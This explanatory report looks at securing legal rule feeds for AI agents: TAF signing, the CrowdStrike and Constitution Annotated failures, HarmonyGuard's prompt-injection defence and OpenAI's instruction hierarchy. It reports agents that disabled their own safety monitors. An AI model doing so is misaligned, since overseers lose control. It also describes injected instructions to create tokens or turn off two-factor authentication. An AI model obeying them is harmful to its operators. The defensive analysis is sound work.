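If an attacker changes one word in version 3, the identifiers of version 3 and every later version change too. Git alone does not stop the attacker from recalculating them and presenting the altered history as real. TAF therefore adds a separate record, in which the publisher signs the identifier of each version it approves. The attacker cannot produce those signatures without the publisher's keys.

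The signed record follows The Update Framework (TUF), a system for securing software updates that Google, Microsoft and Amazon have adopted. TUF verifies only the latest version of a program and treats anything older as a possible attack. Courts need old versions of the law, so TAF applies TUF's checks to every version. Its updater, the program that fetches new law, starts from the last version it verified and checks each later one in order. If a version fails, the updater stops and keeps the last valid one.

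In one experiment by Vaderna and colleagues, an attacker added an unsigned change and a careless publisher then placed a properly signed version on top of it. The updater stopped at the unsigned change, even though the newest version was valid. This strictness protects the history, but it may let someone with write access to the server and no keys delay genuine amendments. Until the publisher repairs the record, an agent that relies on TAF would keep following the old law.

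### Who has to sign

TUF divides the power to approve an update between four roles, each with its own keys:

- The root role decides which keys count for every role.
- The targets role approves the content.
- The snapshot role lists the current version of each signed record, so that nobody can combine old records with new ones.
- The timestamp role confirms that the snapshot is recent.

A publisher can divide the targets role further. One official can sign the legal text while another signs the design of the web pages, so a thief who steals the design key cannot approve a change to the text.

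Important roles require signatures from several keys. A typical root role needs three of six, and the publisher keeps those keys offline on hardware devices. An attacker who steals two keys cannot change who may sign. If the publisher loses three, it can still use the other three to appoint replacements. If each key has a 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief obtains at least three is about 0.2 per cent. If the publisher keeps all six in one drawer, the thefts are no longer independent and the threshold adds very little protection.

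A threshold also gives several people the chance to refuse a change, but it does not ensure that they read the change. When staff are ready to publish, TAF prompts them to insert their devices and handles the rest. If three officials each assume that a colleague has checked the text, they can approve a mistake as easily as one official can.

### Old versions and legal dates

An attacker without keys can still carry out a replay attack by presenting an old version of the law, with its genuine signatures, as current. TUF protects against this by numbering the signed records, so that software can refuse a record with a lower number than one it has already verified. The records also carry expiry dates, which help software notice when somebody is holding back newer records. Vaderna and colleagues tested the numbering by restoring an old record with valid signatures, and the updater rejected it.

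If an attacker deletes the latest versions of the law along with their signatures, the remaining versions still form a valid chain, and a new user has no earlier number to compare. Vaderna and colleagues acknowledged in a conference talk that a new user can detect the deletion only with an earlier copy or a trusted mirror, meaning a copy that another institution maintains. An agent that starts on a fresh cloud server every morning has the same problem each time, unless its operator saves the last version it verified.

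TAF lets the publisher sign legal dates, such as the date a law takes effect, together with the text, so an attacker cannot change a date without invalidating the signature. The archive keeps law that has not yet taken effect in a separate branch, and an automated process on the publisher's side merges it into the main branch on its effective date. TAF has no trusted clock, so a wrong clock in that process could make a correctly signed law current too early. TAF also accepts any effective date the publisher signs, even if it is wrong.

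### Three kinds of attacker

Vaderna and colleagues designed TAF against three classes of attacker.

| Attacker | Could achieve | Could not achieve without more keys |
|---|---|---|
| A state that controls hosting companies, domain names or network traffic | Block access, or show a new user an outdated archive | Sign a new version of the law |
| An insider, or someone who takes over an employee's account or device | Use one signing key and leak unpublished drafts | Approve a change that needs several keys |
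| An outsider who breaks into a hosting service or publishing system | Change the files on the server and halt updates | Make the updater accept the changed files |

The first row assumes that the state cannot reach the offline keys. A government could instead pressure the people who hold them, and TAF would accept a false version if enough of them signed it.

The researchers report that the updater detected five of seven attacks, detected one only for some users, and missed one. In three of the five, the attacker could write to the archive but had no keys, and altered progressively more of its records. In the fourth, the attacker stole the snapshot and timestamp keys and served old records. In the fifth, the attacker edited the legal dates. The updater detected the deletion of recent versions for existing users but not for new ones. In the attack it missed, the attacker had enough keys for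 every role, and the updater accepted the malicious law without warning.

Vaderna and colleagues also report no silent acceptance in any of these tests, which is hard to reconcile with the last result. They chose the attacks themselves, so the tests are good evidence that the design works as intended but weaker evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who finds a flaw they had not thought of.

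Verification is fast enough that an agent need not skip it to save time. On a fast desktop computer, the updater verified about 140 to 165 approved versions per second. It took 20.8 seconds to verify the city of San Mateo's whole history of 3,346 versions, and less than a third of a second to add a new one. The first copy of Washington, D.C.'s archive took 230 seconds, but nearly all of that was downloading, and verification took only 3.6 seconds.

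The guarantee has a time limit. Git still uses SHA-1, an old hash function for which researchers have produced different files with the same hash. The current deployments aim to keep their archives verifiable for ten years, and longer periods will require newer cryptography.

Anyone who wants this protection has to run the check. TAF lets software refuse a version of the law that malicious actors have changed, though NYU describes it, less accurately, as stopping them from changing the law. An agent that only reads the publisher's web page would take in whatever the page shows. In December 2025 the University of Wisconsin Law School, whose professor BJ Ard co-leads the project, announced that Maryland had become the first state to publish its regulations through TAF. Software can fetch them in a structured format through an interface, which the law school calls "ready for AI". An operator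 that connects an agent to the interface would still need to ensure that the agent or its supplier verifies the signatures.

### A library as a witness

A publisher that holds all the keys could rewrite its own archive or close it. TAF therefore lets libraries and other institutions keep copies and sign a record of each version they have seen. In *Poster*, Nikolić, Vaderna and colleagues describe the first library to do this, the National Indian Law Library, which mirrors the laws of five tribal governments.

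Before an institution such as a library mirrors an archive, it confirms a starting version with the publisher or through another trusted channel. The library's system then fetches and verifies new versions every 24 hours, without dedicated hardware. If a government later denied having published a text, the library's signed record would be evidence against the denial.

Nikolić and colleagues say that institutions "witness rather than vote". If two mirrors differ, the software does not simply accept the version that most institutions hold, because a government might have forced every institution in its territory to adopt the same false history, and a single copy abroad could be the true one. The team has not yet found a way to resolve such conflicts, so an agent that encountered one would need a person to decide which copy to use.

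The library's IT administrators also decide when to update its public website. After verification, scripts restyle each tribe's pages, change the links and add headers, and the results go into a separate archive for the administrators to put online. A tribe's signature covers only its original file, so if a script dropped a paragraph, the earlier check would not reveal it.

Signing can also preserve old mistakes. While preparing to adopt TAF, several publishers reviewed decades of material and found missing paragraphs and wrong numbering that dated back to the 1970s. If they had signed the old files without this review, every later check would have confirmed that the faulty text was authentic. TAF's permanent history helps after a correction, because the publisher has to add a new version and cannot overwrite the old one, so anyone can see what an agent would have read before the change.

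### CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024

Security software shows how much damage an authentic file can do when every machine activates it immediately. CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches customers' computers for signs of attack, and the company changes what it looks for by sending small files of detection patterns. In *ICYMI* (2024), the House Homeland Security Committee's account of a congressional hearing, CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers says the company sends 10 to 12 a day. Like the files in a rule feed, these contain data that changes how a program behaves without changing its code. However, no one had a legal duty to load them, as they would with law.

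CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of pattern that the company introduced in February 2024. It was meant to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. Its definition had 21 fields, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

Nobody noticed the missing value for months. The 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, in the tests and in the first four patterns that CrowdStrike released, so Falcon never had to look the value up. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more patterns, and one of them required a specific value in the 21st field.

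The company's validation program checked the patterns before release, but it relied on the same faulty definition:

- Validation before release: the pattern uses 21 fields and the definition has 21, so it passes.
- Use on a customer's computer: the pattern uses 21 fields and the code supplies 20 values, so Falcon tries to read a value that does not exist.

Falcon had no check to stop this attempt, which accessed invalid memory. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed Windows as well.

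CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released the patterns because the new type had passed a stress test in March, the earlier patterns had worked, and staff trusted the validation program. None of this involved running the new file on a real computer. A single test machine would probably have crashed and exposed the problem.

Checks on the file's origin could not have helped, because the faulty file came from CrowdStrike and arrived intact. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024) confirms that no cyberattack was involved. According to the company's *Tech Analysis* (2024), Falcon checks that it is connected to CrowdStrike's own servers and that each file matches its expected hash. These checks differ from TAF's signatures but serve a similar purpose.

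The company had no staged rollout, which would have sent these files to a few machines first and to the rest only if nothing broke. Meyers told Congress that the update went to all customers "in one session". CrowdStrike released it at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). This was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations running critical services. The outage disrupted flights, emergency services and several federal agencies.

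Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but those that had crashed needed repair, at first by hand and one at a time. *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024) dates the company's automated repair to 22 July and reports that about 99 per cent of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July. The committee's chairman asked who had decided to launch the update, and whether AI had done so. Meyers replied that AI had made no decision and that the release was part of a standard process.

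### Control over timing

Before the failure, customers could run a version of the Falcon program one or two releases old, but they could not delay the pattern files. Even a cautious customer that delayed every new version of the program therefore received each new pattern immediately.

CrowdStrike resumed these updates on 7 August 2024 with a staged rollout. A new file now goes to the company's own machines first and then to successively larger groups of customers. If it causes crashes or a jump in false alarms, CrowdStrike can withdraw it before it reaches the next group. The company also added checks that the number of fields in a pattern matches the number of values available. CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* (2024), from a nonprofit that helps state and local governments with security, lists three settings that customers can now choose:

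| Setting | When a pattern file arrives | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | As soon as it has worked on CrowdStrike's own machines | The customer may be the first to meet a fault |
| General availability, the default | In stages, after early-access customers have received it | Protection against new attacks comes later |
| Pause | Never, until the customer changes the setting | Protection weakens over time |

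TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates* reports that Meyers described the option to wait as new and warned that customers who use it will not have the latest threat intelligence. The default setting also depends on other customers choosing early access. If every customer waited, only CrowdStrike's own machines would test a file before its general release.

Google made a similar mistake in June 2025. According to its incident report, quoted in Willison (2025), Google had changed the program that checks its cloud customers' requests against policies. It released the new code region by region, but nothing triggered the faulty part until 12 June, when a policy with blank fields entered the system. The policy data spread around the world within seconds, and the program crashed everywhere. Like CrowdStrike, Google had staged the release of its code more carefully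 than the release of the data the code would read.

An operator can also roll out legal rules in stages, but a staged rollout works best when a fault produces a visible symptom, such as a crash. An agent that applies the wrong income limit to a benefit keeps running and refuses people who qualify. To catch the error, someone would have to check decisions by the first agents updated against cases whose correct answers are known.

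A new law also usually takes effect for everyone on the same day. If an operator gives a new reporting threshold to 5 per cent of its agents on that day and to the rest a week later, most of them will break the law for a week. The operator therefore has to finish the rollout before the rule takes effect, for example by letting a few agents calculate results under the new rule without acting on them. There is time for this with American sales tax files, which are released a month before the new rates start, but not with an emergency rule that takes effect on publication. Pausing a rollout is riskier too, because the operator may be liable for breaking a rule it chose not to load.

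### The missing sections of Article I

The Library of Congress runs the Constitution Annotated, a website that presents the US Constitution with explanations of how courts have interpreted it. The site had almost 15 million visitors in the 2025 financial year. Between 4 and 6 August 2025 it showed an incomplete version of Article I, which sets out the powers of Congress. The text ended after Clause 12 of Section 8, so the rest of that section and all of Sections 9 and 10 were missing.

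In *Management Advisory Memorandum*, Benoit (2026), the Library's inspector general, traces the missing text to a routine update that a staff member made on 4 August to add notes on recent Supreme Court decisions. One link to an essay about Clause 12 lacked a topic tag, which the site uses to group related notes. The site's software needed the tag to process the file, and without it left out the rest of Article I. The software seems to have had the missing text in the file but not displayed it.

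Staff could preview pages on a test server, but one staff member told the inspector general that it "crashes a lot" and did not always match what the public would see. The Library learned of the problem from the public on 5 August and made a corrected file that afternoon. At 10:57 a.m. the next day, someone accidentally overwrote the corrected file with the older one, and it happened again at 12:06 p.m. Axios' *Library of Congress blames "coding error" for missing sections of online Constitution* (2025) reports that the text was back by about 2 p.m., and the Library closed the incident by 4:45 p.m.

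Some people suspected a political motive. One of the missing clauses protects habeas corpus, the right to have a court decide whether a detention is lawful, and Rep. Mark Takano's *Library of Congress Erases Parts of Constitution from Website* (2025) notes that President Trump and his allies had talked about suspending that right. Benoit found no sign of wrongdoing or outside influence. The omission did not change the law, as Putterman (2025) explains in *Yes, sections of the Constitution were missing on a government website*.

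Software that treated the page as its only source would have reached different conclusions:

| Question | Conclusion from the incomplete page | Constitution |
|---|---|---|
| May Congress maintain a navy? | No power found | Yes, under Section 8 |
| May the government suspend habeas corpus in peacetime? | No restriction found | Only in a rebellion or invasion, if public safety requires it (Section 9) |
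| May a federal official accept a gift from a foreign state? | No restriction found | Not without the consent of Congress (Section 9) |
| May a state coin its own money? | No restriction found | No, under Section 10 |

The same omission would have made an agent too strict about the navy and too permissive about the other three. The second error is harder to notice, because an agent that finds no prohibition just goes ahead. A program that compared the page with its July version and read every difference as an amendment would have treated these clauses as repealed. The Library posted a notice about "data issues" on the site around noon on 6 August, but a program that extracted only the constitutional text would have missed it.

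A simple comparison with an earlier copy or the National Archives website would have caught the fault on the first day. According to 404 Media's *Constitution Sections on Due Process and Foreign Gifts Just Vanished*, archived copies of the page had hardly changed since 2019, and the National Archives still had the full text online. Software could have held back any version that deleted a clause without identifying the amendment that repealed it. Instead, members of an online forum noticed the gap by reading the page.

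After the incident, the Library changed its formatting rules to help staff detect incorrect files. An expert at the Government Publishing Office advised further changes so that editors would see such errors while they worked. Benoit also notes that the Library had received money to run the site but not to develop it.

### Matching defences to failures

Each defence below would have caught only some of these failures. The second column covers an outsider who changes signed law on a server, as in the TAF experiments.

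| Defence | Outsider changes the law on a server | CrowdStrike's update | Missing text of Article I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Stop it if the outsider has no keys | No help: the file was genuine | No help: the file was genuine |
| Threshold of several signers | Stops it even if the outsider steals one key | Helps only if a signer tests the file | Helps only if a signer checks the finished page |
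| Replay protection | Stops an old version from replacing a newer one for existing users | No help: the file was new | Could have kept the older file from overwriting the correction |
| Comparison of versions | Reveals changed or deleted text if a good copy exists | Reveals the new value in field 21, but not that it will cause a crash | Reveals the missing sections immediately |
| Staged rollout | Gives people time to notice before every agent is affected | Limits the crashes to the first group | Helps only if someone checks the first group's text |
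| Rollback | Restores the last good version | Protects machines that have not yet loaded the file | Restores the text, as long as staff pick the right file |

Replay protection can block a rollback, the return to an earlier version after a bad update. Suppose version 8 of a rule file is faulty and the publisher wants everyone to return to version 7. Software with replay protection will refuse version 7 because its number is too low, so the publisher has to sign the old contents again as version 9. A publisher that keeps its keys in separate offices for safety may take longer to gather enough key holders to sign, which delays the correction. Operators could let their staff override the number check in an emergency, but an attacker might then persuade those staff to load an outdated rule.

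The earlier version of a legal rule may be wrong too, because the law may have changed since. For example, the payments agent's reporting threshold falls from 10,000 to 5,000 on 1 March. If the bank finds a fault in the new code on 3 March and goes back to the old code, the threshold returns to 10,000 and the bank misses required reports. The bank could still run the agent on the old code if staff reviewed every group of payments between 5,000 and 10,000 until a corrected version was ready.

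## Language-model agents that read rule text themselves

In the earlier cases, someone had put the tax files, blocklists and detection patterns into a usable form before software received them. A language-model agent can instead interpret an amendment itself and act on it seconds later, so there is no code for anyone to inspect first.

A conventional program also keeps its instructions separate from the data it loads. A county's name in a tax file can't make a seller's software email customers unless the software has a serious flaw. A language model receives the operator's instructions, the customer's request and the fetched rule as one long text. Labels show where each part came from, but the model treats the parts differently only because it was trained to, and it sometimes fails to do so.

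Legal text makes suspicious instructions harder to identify because much of it consists of commands. An agent that summarises emails can treat "send this file to the address below" as suspicious wherever it appears. But a regulator's feed is full of similar sentences telling banks to report a transfer, freeze an account or send a record to an office. A model that ignored every order in fetched material would also ignore the law, so it has to work out which orders are genuine and which ones its operator wants it to follow.

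If the agent interprets the text anew for each case, its reading may also change. "Related payments" could mean payments from the same sender on Monday and payments to the same recipient on Tuesday, and no version number would show the difference. An operator can reduce this risk by having a model interpret each rule once and save the result for other agents to apply.

### HarmonyGuard's policy store

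*HarmonyGuard* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that protects web agents, which use a browser to do things like book flights or post comments. A Web Agent does the task, a Policy Agent maintains a store of rules, and a Utility Agent checks the Web Agent's work against those rules.

1. The Policy Agent extracts the text of a PDF, web page or text file.
2. It picks out individual policies, and a language model rewrites them to resolve ambiguities and remove repetition.
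3. It merges entries that mean the same thing and saves each policy in a fixed form, with a description, definitions, scope, risk level, identification number and examples of violations.
4. As the Web Agent works, the Utility Agent looks at its latest reasoning and the step before it. It gives two yes-or-no answers: whether the agent is breaking a policy, and whether it has strayed from its task.
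5. If either answer is yes, the Utility Agent writes advice and the Web Agent tries again.
6. If the agent broke a policy, the system saves the case as an example for later checks, unless it is more than 85 per cent similar to one already in the store.

Most of the power lies in the second step, because when the Policy Agent resolves an ambiguity, it acts as the encoder for every agent that uses the store. The stored policy does not show that another reading existed, and no person has to approve it. Chen and colleagues mention human supervision only as a possible extension for high-risk uses.

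The sixth step, called a policy update, adds examples of violations. The store keeps up to five examples for low-risk policies, seven for medium and ten for high, and drops the oldest when full. This helps the checker recognise new tricks, but it does not revise a rule when the source document changes. The form also has no field for dates, so an agent could not learn from the store that an amendment starts on 1 March.

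### How well it worked

Chen and colleagues tested the system on two existing sets of tasks. In one, WASP, pages from GitHub and Reddit contained planted instructions, either as plain text or in links. WASP has 84 tasks, and the reported percentages match 21 for each combination of site and format. The Web Agent in these tests used GPT-4o.

| Planted instruction | Complied with policy, no defence | Policy document pasted into the prompt | HarmonyGuard |
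|---|---|---|---|
| Text on GitHub | 12 of 21 | 20 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Link on GitHub | 8 of 21 | 12 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Text on Reddit | 14 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Link on Reddit | 12 of 21 | 12 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Total | 46 of 84 | 65 of 84 | 81 of 84 |

The undefended agent broke the policy in 45 per cent of tasks, and HarmonyGuard cut this to 4 per cent. Pasting in the raw document worked almost as well against plain text but did little about links. Another language model judged compliance in this test, so some of the counts may be slightly wrong.

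The second set, ST-WebAgentBench, has 235 tasks with rules about obtaining consent, staying within boundaries and carrying out actions properly. HarmonyGuard raised compliance by about four percentage points in each category, to between 91.5 and 99.4 per cent. But the agent completed only 5 to 8 per cent of tasks while following the rules, compared with 3 to 7 per cent without a defence. An agent that rarely finishes a task has fewer chances to break a rule, so these rates are poor evidence of how well a more capable agent would comply.

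With a smaller model as the Web Agent, showing the checker the agent's entire history instead of two steps left compliance nearly unchanged, but the agent completed fewer tasks within the rules. The checker had started attributing earlier violations to the current step.

The saved examples had a small effect. Over three rounds of WASP, the agent complied in 81, 80 and 81 of the 84 tasks. It completed 66 tasks while complying in each of the first two rounds and 70 in the third.

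OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, so these rates should not be applied to the models that operators use now. The rates are better evidence for comparing the defences, since every defence was tested on the same pages.

### Where a false document could enter

Chen and colleagues assume that the policy documents and the servers that supply them can be trusted. They tested hostile web pages but not a false policy, so their tests do not cover the part of the system most like a rule feed.

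A false policy could enter in several places. Someone could change the document at its source or replace it on the way to the Policy Agent. A signature would reveal the replacement, but not a false text that the real publisher had signed. A document could also contain text written to alter what the Policy Agent extracts. When the agent merges similar entries, a false rule could absorb a genuine one. The saved examples also carry some risk, because they describe encounters with hostile pages and may include an attacker's words.

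In one of the paper's worked examples, the Web Agent's task was to post "we are working on it" on a software project's page. The page had a notice, headed "ATTENTION", with an instruction to create an access token first, and the agent began to do so. The Utility Agent matched this behaviour to two stored policies, and the Web Agent returned to posting its comment. If a false policy in the store had required such tokens, the Utility Agent might have found nothing wrong, or even corrected an agent that refused to create one. Until somebody removes it, a false policy affects every agent that relies on the store, not just those that visit a hostile web page.

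### How OpenAI ranks fetched law

The company that develops the model also decides how much a fetched rule counts. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. An instruction at a higher level overrides one below it. Applied to a bank's payments agent, the October 2025 edition works as follows:

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Example for a payments agent |
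|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec only | Treat fetched text as information, not orders, by default |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or a separate message | Operate within applicable law |
| Developer | Mainly the bank that builds on the model | Report transfers above the threshold |
| User | Mainly the person using the agent | Pay this invoice |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as defaults that context can override | Avoid swearing in messages |
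| None | Tool outputs, quoted text and attached files | The amendment fetched from the regulator |

The duty to obey the law ranks near the top, where neither the bank nor its customers can remove it, but the text of a law that the agent fetches ranks at the bottom. These rankings are compatible because a document can be written like a law without being one. Before the agent can apply the duty, though, it has to decide whether a document states the applicable law, and it can't tell a genuine amendment from a good forgery by the text alone.

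OpenAI also forbids its models to act as enforcers of the law, for instance by reporting wrongdoing on their own initiative. Suppose the bank has never told its agent to follow the regulator's feed, and the agent comes across the lower threshold while doing something else. The bank now has a legal duty to file more reports, but the agent has no instruction to file them. The cautious course would be to tell the bank about the amendment and wait for instructions.

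OpenAI does not let its own rules reach a model through a feed. A model must follow the version of the Model Spec on which OpenAI trained it and ignore earlier, later or alternative versions, including any it finds online. This makes changes slower but prevents anyone from changing the model's basic constraints by editing a web page.

The October 2025 edition is no longer current. OpenAI revised it in December 2025 and August 2026, then reorganised it around five values on 29 October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The new edition updates the chain of command, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new text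 and its predecessor "philosophically and practically similar". The ranking is therefore probably the same, though the wording of particular rules may have changed.

The ranking also does not guarantee how a model will behave. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the new edition of the Model Spec and said it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Reuters.

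### Anthropic's principals, and a change of model

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the constitution that guides Anthropic's Claude models recognises three "principals" whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its interface, and the end users. A regulator is not one of them, so a bank that wants Claude to follow a regulator's feed should say so in its own instructions and not expect the feed to carry authority by itself.

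Anthropic may also give Claude extra guidelines on particular subjects, including attempts to bypass its safeguards and its use of outside tools. So Anthropic could change how Claude handles a connected feed even if the regulator and the bank changed nothing.

Replacing the model can have the same effect. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models. In January, it had unintentionally reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned at one setting, and it restored the setting on 4 February. Both changes concerned ChatGPT, not agents that companies had built themselves. But if a supplier replaces the model behind an operator's agent, the new model may interpret a legal provision differently. The operator would need to rerun its test cases after a change of model as well as after a change of rule.

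### Giving a feed limited authority

An operator can delegate authority to a source that has none of its own. Under OpenAI's October 2025 rules, the operator does this by writing an ordinary instruction outside any quotation marks or data block, and can limit that authority to one subject.

In OpenAI's example, a shop's customer service agent is not allowed to offer free shipping. The shop gives the agent a customer's communication preferences and tells it to use them only for style. The preferences include instructions to end every message by thanking the customer for shopping there and to grant any shipping discount the customer wants. The agent should thank the customer but refuse the discount.

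The bank could similarly instruct its payments agent to use the feed to set the reporting threshold and its start date, and to treat everything else in it as information. If the feed contained a command to stop keeping records, the bank's instruction would give the agent no reason to obey it. This limit would not protect against a false threshold, because the agent is allowed to take the threshold from the feed.

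The bank could also give the feed too much authority by accident. If its software pasted the feed into the bank's own instructions, the model would treat every sentence of the feed as coming from the bank. Later instructions override earlier ones at the same level, so a faulty amendment could override a safeguard the bank had written. An instruction to "follow all rules from this feed" is almost as broad, because it leaves the model to decide what counts as a rule.

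Sometimes the model infers that it has permission to follow instructions it reads. A programmer who asks a coding assistant to add a feature normally expects it to follow the project's instruction files, so OpenAI lets the assistant give those files some authority without being told to. In October 2025, OpenAI extended this to other relevant tool outputs, provided that following them fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. However, an agent might conclude that the operator wants it to obey everything in a rule feed simply because the operator connected the feed.

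Agents can interpret their authority too broadly even without an attacker. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI reported in October 2026. One agent switched off safety alerts after being told not to send messages on a workplace chat app, and another removed its monitor while copying code. OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or evading oversight.

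To prevent such misunderstandings, OpenAI's October 2025 rules require a user and an agent to share a clear "scope of autonomy" that covers which subgoals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a structured form that software can enforce, with fields such as the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time. Only the original user or developer can widen the scope, and an agent may not modify itself without explicit authorisation. For the payments agent, the bank could write a scope that lets the feed change the reporting threshold but not the spending cap, the list of recipients or the monitoring settings.

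OpenAI's closest example to a rule feed is a company's internal wiki. A user asks the agent to carry out the IT department's updated security procedures, but an attacker has inserted instructions among the normal policies to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator access. The agent should notice that these steps contradict ordinary security practice and ask the user to confirm them.

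The model's common sense protects the operator when a false instruction is outlandish, but less so the more routine the false rule looks. For example, a reporting threshold of 8,000 instead of 5,000 doesn't contradict the model's background knowledge, and regulators do change thresholds.

### Prompt injection in a feed

An official feed offers fewer opportunities for prompt injection than the open web, because few people can publish to it. But regulators also publish consultation responses, attachments and text that firms submit, and an agent that fetches the whole page reads those too.

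A low success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is about 40 per cent. HarmonyGuard's 4 per cent also comes from a fixed set of attacks, whereas a real attacker can study a defence and reword the attack.

HarmonyGuard's checker is a language model that reads the Web Agent's reasoning, including anything the agent repeats from a hostile page. An attacker therefore has to mislead both models, but they may share a weakness. Asking a person to confirm each risky action avoids this problem, but OpenAI warns that users who must approve trivial steps may start to approve everything out of habit.

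### Keeping fetched text from choosing actions

A stronger defence assumes that some injections will fool a model and limits what a fooled model can do. The bank could divide the work on the amendment as follows:

1. Ordinary software fetches the document from an address that the bank has fixed in advance.
2. A reading model receives the text and fills in a short form. It has no access to payments, customer data, email or the web.
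3. Ordinary software checks the form. The threshold must be a number within a plausible range, and the start date must be a real date.
4. The payments agent receives the checked values and never sees the document.

If the document contains an order to pay an outside account, the order isn't carried out, because the reading model can't make payments and the payments agent never receives it. An attacker who fools the reading model can still make it enter a wrong number. The bank has to guard against that separately, for example by having a person compare large changes with the official text.

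The division works only for rules that fit on a form. To decide whether two payments are "related", the acting agent may need the definition itself, so some fetched text has to reach it. The bank's software can then track which values came from the feed and refuse to use them for sensitive purposes, such as choosing who receives money or customer records. The bank can also withhold permissions that the job doesn't require. An agent that files reports doesn't need to edit its own monitoring, and if its account can't, a mistaken or injected instruction to switch the monitoring off will fail.

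These limits are more dependable than a sentence in the prompt because ordinary software applies them regardless of the model's output. But they only restrict the actions on the list, so if the bank forgets that the agent can also export files, the agent can still export them.

### What a fixed format stops

The form in the second step protects the payments agent only if its fields accept a narrow range of values. HarmonyGuard also stores its policies in a fixed structure, but its description, definitions and scope fields hold free text that a language model later reads. An instruction can reach the model through such a field almost as easily as through the original document.

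| What arrives in the feed | Form with numbers, dates and listed choices only | Form with free-text fields |
|---|---|---|
| An order to email the customer list | Has no field for it | May carry it to the next model |
| A threshold of 50,000 instead of 5,000 | Accepts it unless a range check stops it | Accepts it unless a range check stops it |
| A misleading definition of "related" | Allows only the listed meanings, but may record the wrong one | May carry it to the next model |
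| A genuine exception for payments to hospitals | Loses it if the designer did not foresee it | Can keep it |

The last row shows the risk of a narrow form. The reading model may interpret the hospital exception correctly, but the form may have no field for it. The agent would then apply the new threshold to hospitals too, even though the form passed every check. The designer can reduce this risk by adding the option "the amendment contains something this form cannot express", which stops the automatic update and sends the document to a person.

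The designer of the form thus decides which kinds of legal change an agent can apply without help. A regulator can change the threshold overnight, but when it first makes an exception for hospitals, someone at the bank has to add a field for it or handle those payments by hand.

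## Designs that bind agents to the law in force

Since late 2025, several teams have proposed designs that are more general than a fixed form and would connect an agent's constraints to whole bodies of law or company policy. The designs differ most in who may change the rules and who must approve a change. So far they exist mainly as specifications and small prototypes.

### Inspection and repair without people

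Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, would remove people from routine compliance work altogether. They argue that AI systems now change so often that a manual compliance review may be out of date as soon as it ends. They address laws about AI systems themselves, such as the EU's AI Act, rather than the banking or tax rules that apply to an agent's work.

Their design has two programs that run in a loop. The Inspector receives current information about the AI system, including its training data, logs and intended use, and checks whether the system complies with the law. If it finds a breach, it sends the Mechanic a diagnosis that identifies, for example, a faulty dataset and the provision it breaks. The Mechanic then edits the system directly, perhaps by filtering the data, retraining the model or amending the documentation. The loop repeats until the Inspector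 finds no breach. If the two programs get stuck, the surrounding software could pause the AI system.

Marino and Lane want each repair to go live automatically. They argue that waiting for a person to test or deploy it would erode a main advantage of the approach, correcting breaches quickly, perhaps before they do harm. This argument is strong when the breach is clear and the repair is easy to reverse. But if the Inspector has misread the law, a harmful repair goes live just as quickly. Marino and Lane acknowledge that needless repairs could even cause a compliant system to break the rules, but they worry more about the Inspector missing a real breach.

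They also raise the more basic difficulty that the Inspector has to decide whether a system complies. Having grey areas in compliance, they write, "jeopardizes the value and viability" of the approach. Grey areas are common, and people who encoded copyright, bankruptcy and biometric rules found them in passages of a few lines.

The design goals specify what information the Inspector needs about the AI system, but not how it receives amendments or who approves its interpretation of them. Whoever maintains the Inspector would therefore control both by default. Marino and Lane suggest that an auditor or regulator could run the Inspector while the developer keeps the Mechanic. This would provide an outside check, but a regulator could then trigger changes to a company's model by updating the Inspector. The developer could still set limits on cost and lost performance, beyond which the Mechanic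 would abandon a repair.

Nobody has built the full loop, and existing tools inspect only parts of a system, such as its documentation or its models. Marino and Lane propose a test set of AI systems that experts have labelled as compliant or not. But several of the tests need an Inspector or a Mechanic already "known to be robust", so they can't be run until someone has built a good version of what they measure.

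### A contract clause that follows the law

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026, keeps a person responsible for each agent but lets software apply that person's decisions. The operator registers the agent to an identified person or company and attaches contracts and policies that software can evaluate. Before the agent does anything with legal consequences, a program called the legal interlock checks the proposed act against these documents. It can allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a responsible person, or forward it to a central system that has information the interlock lacks.

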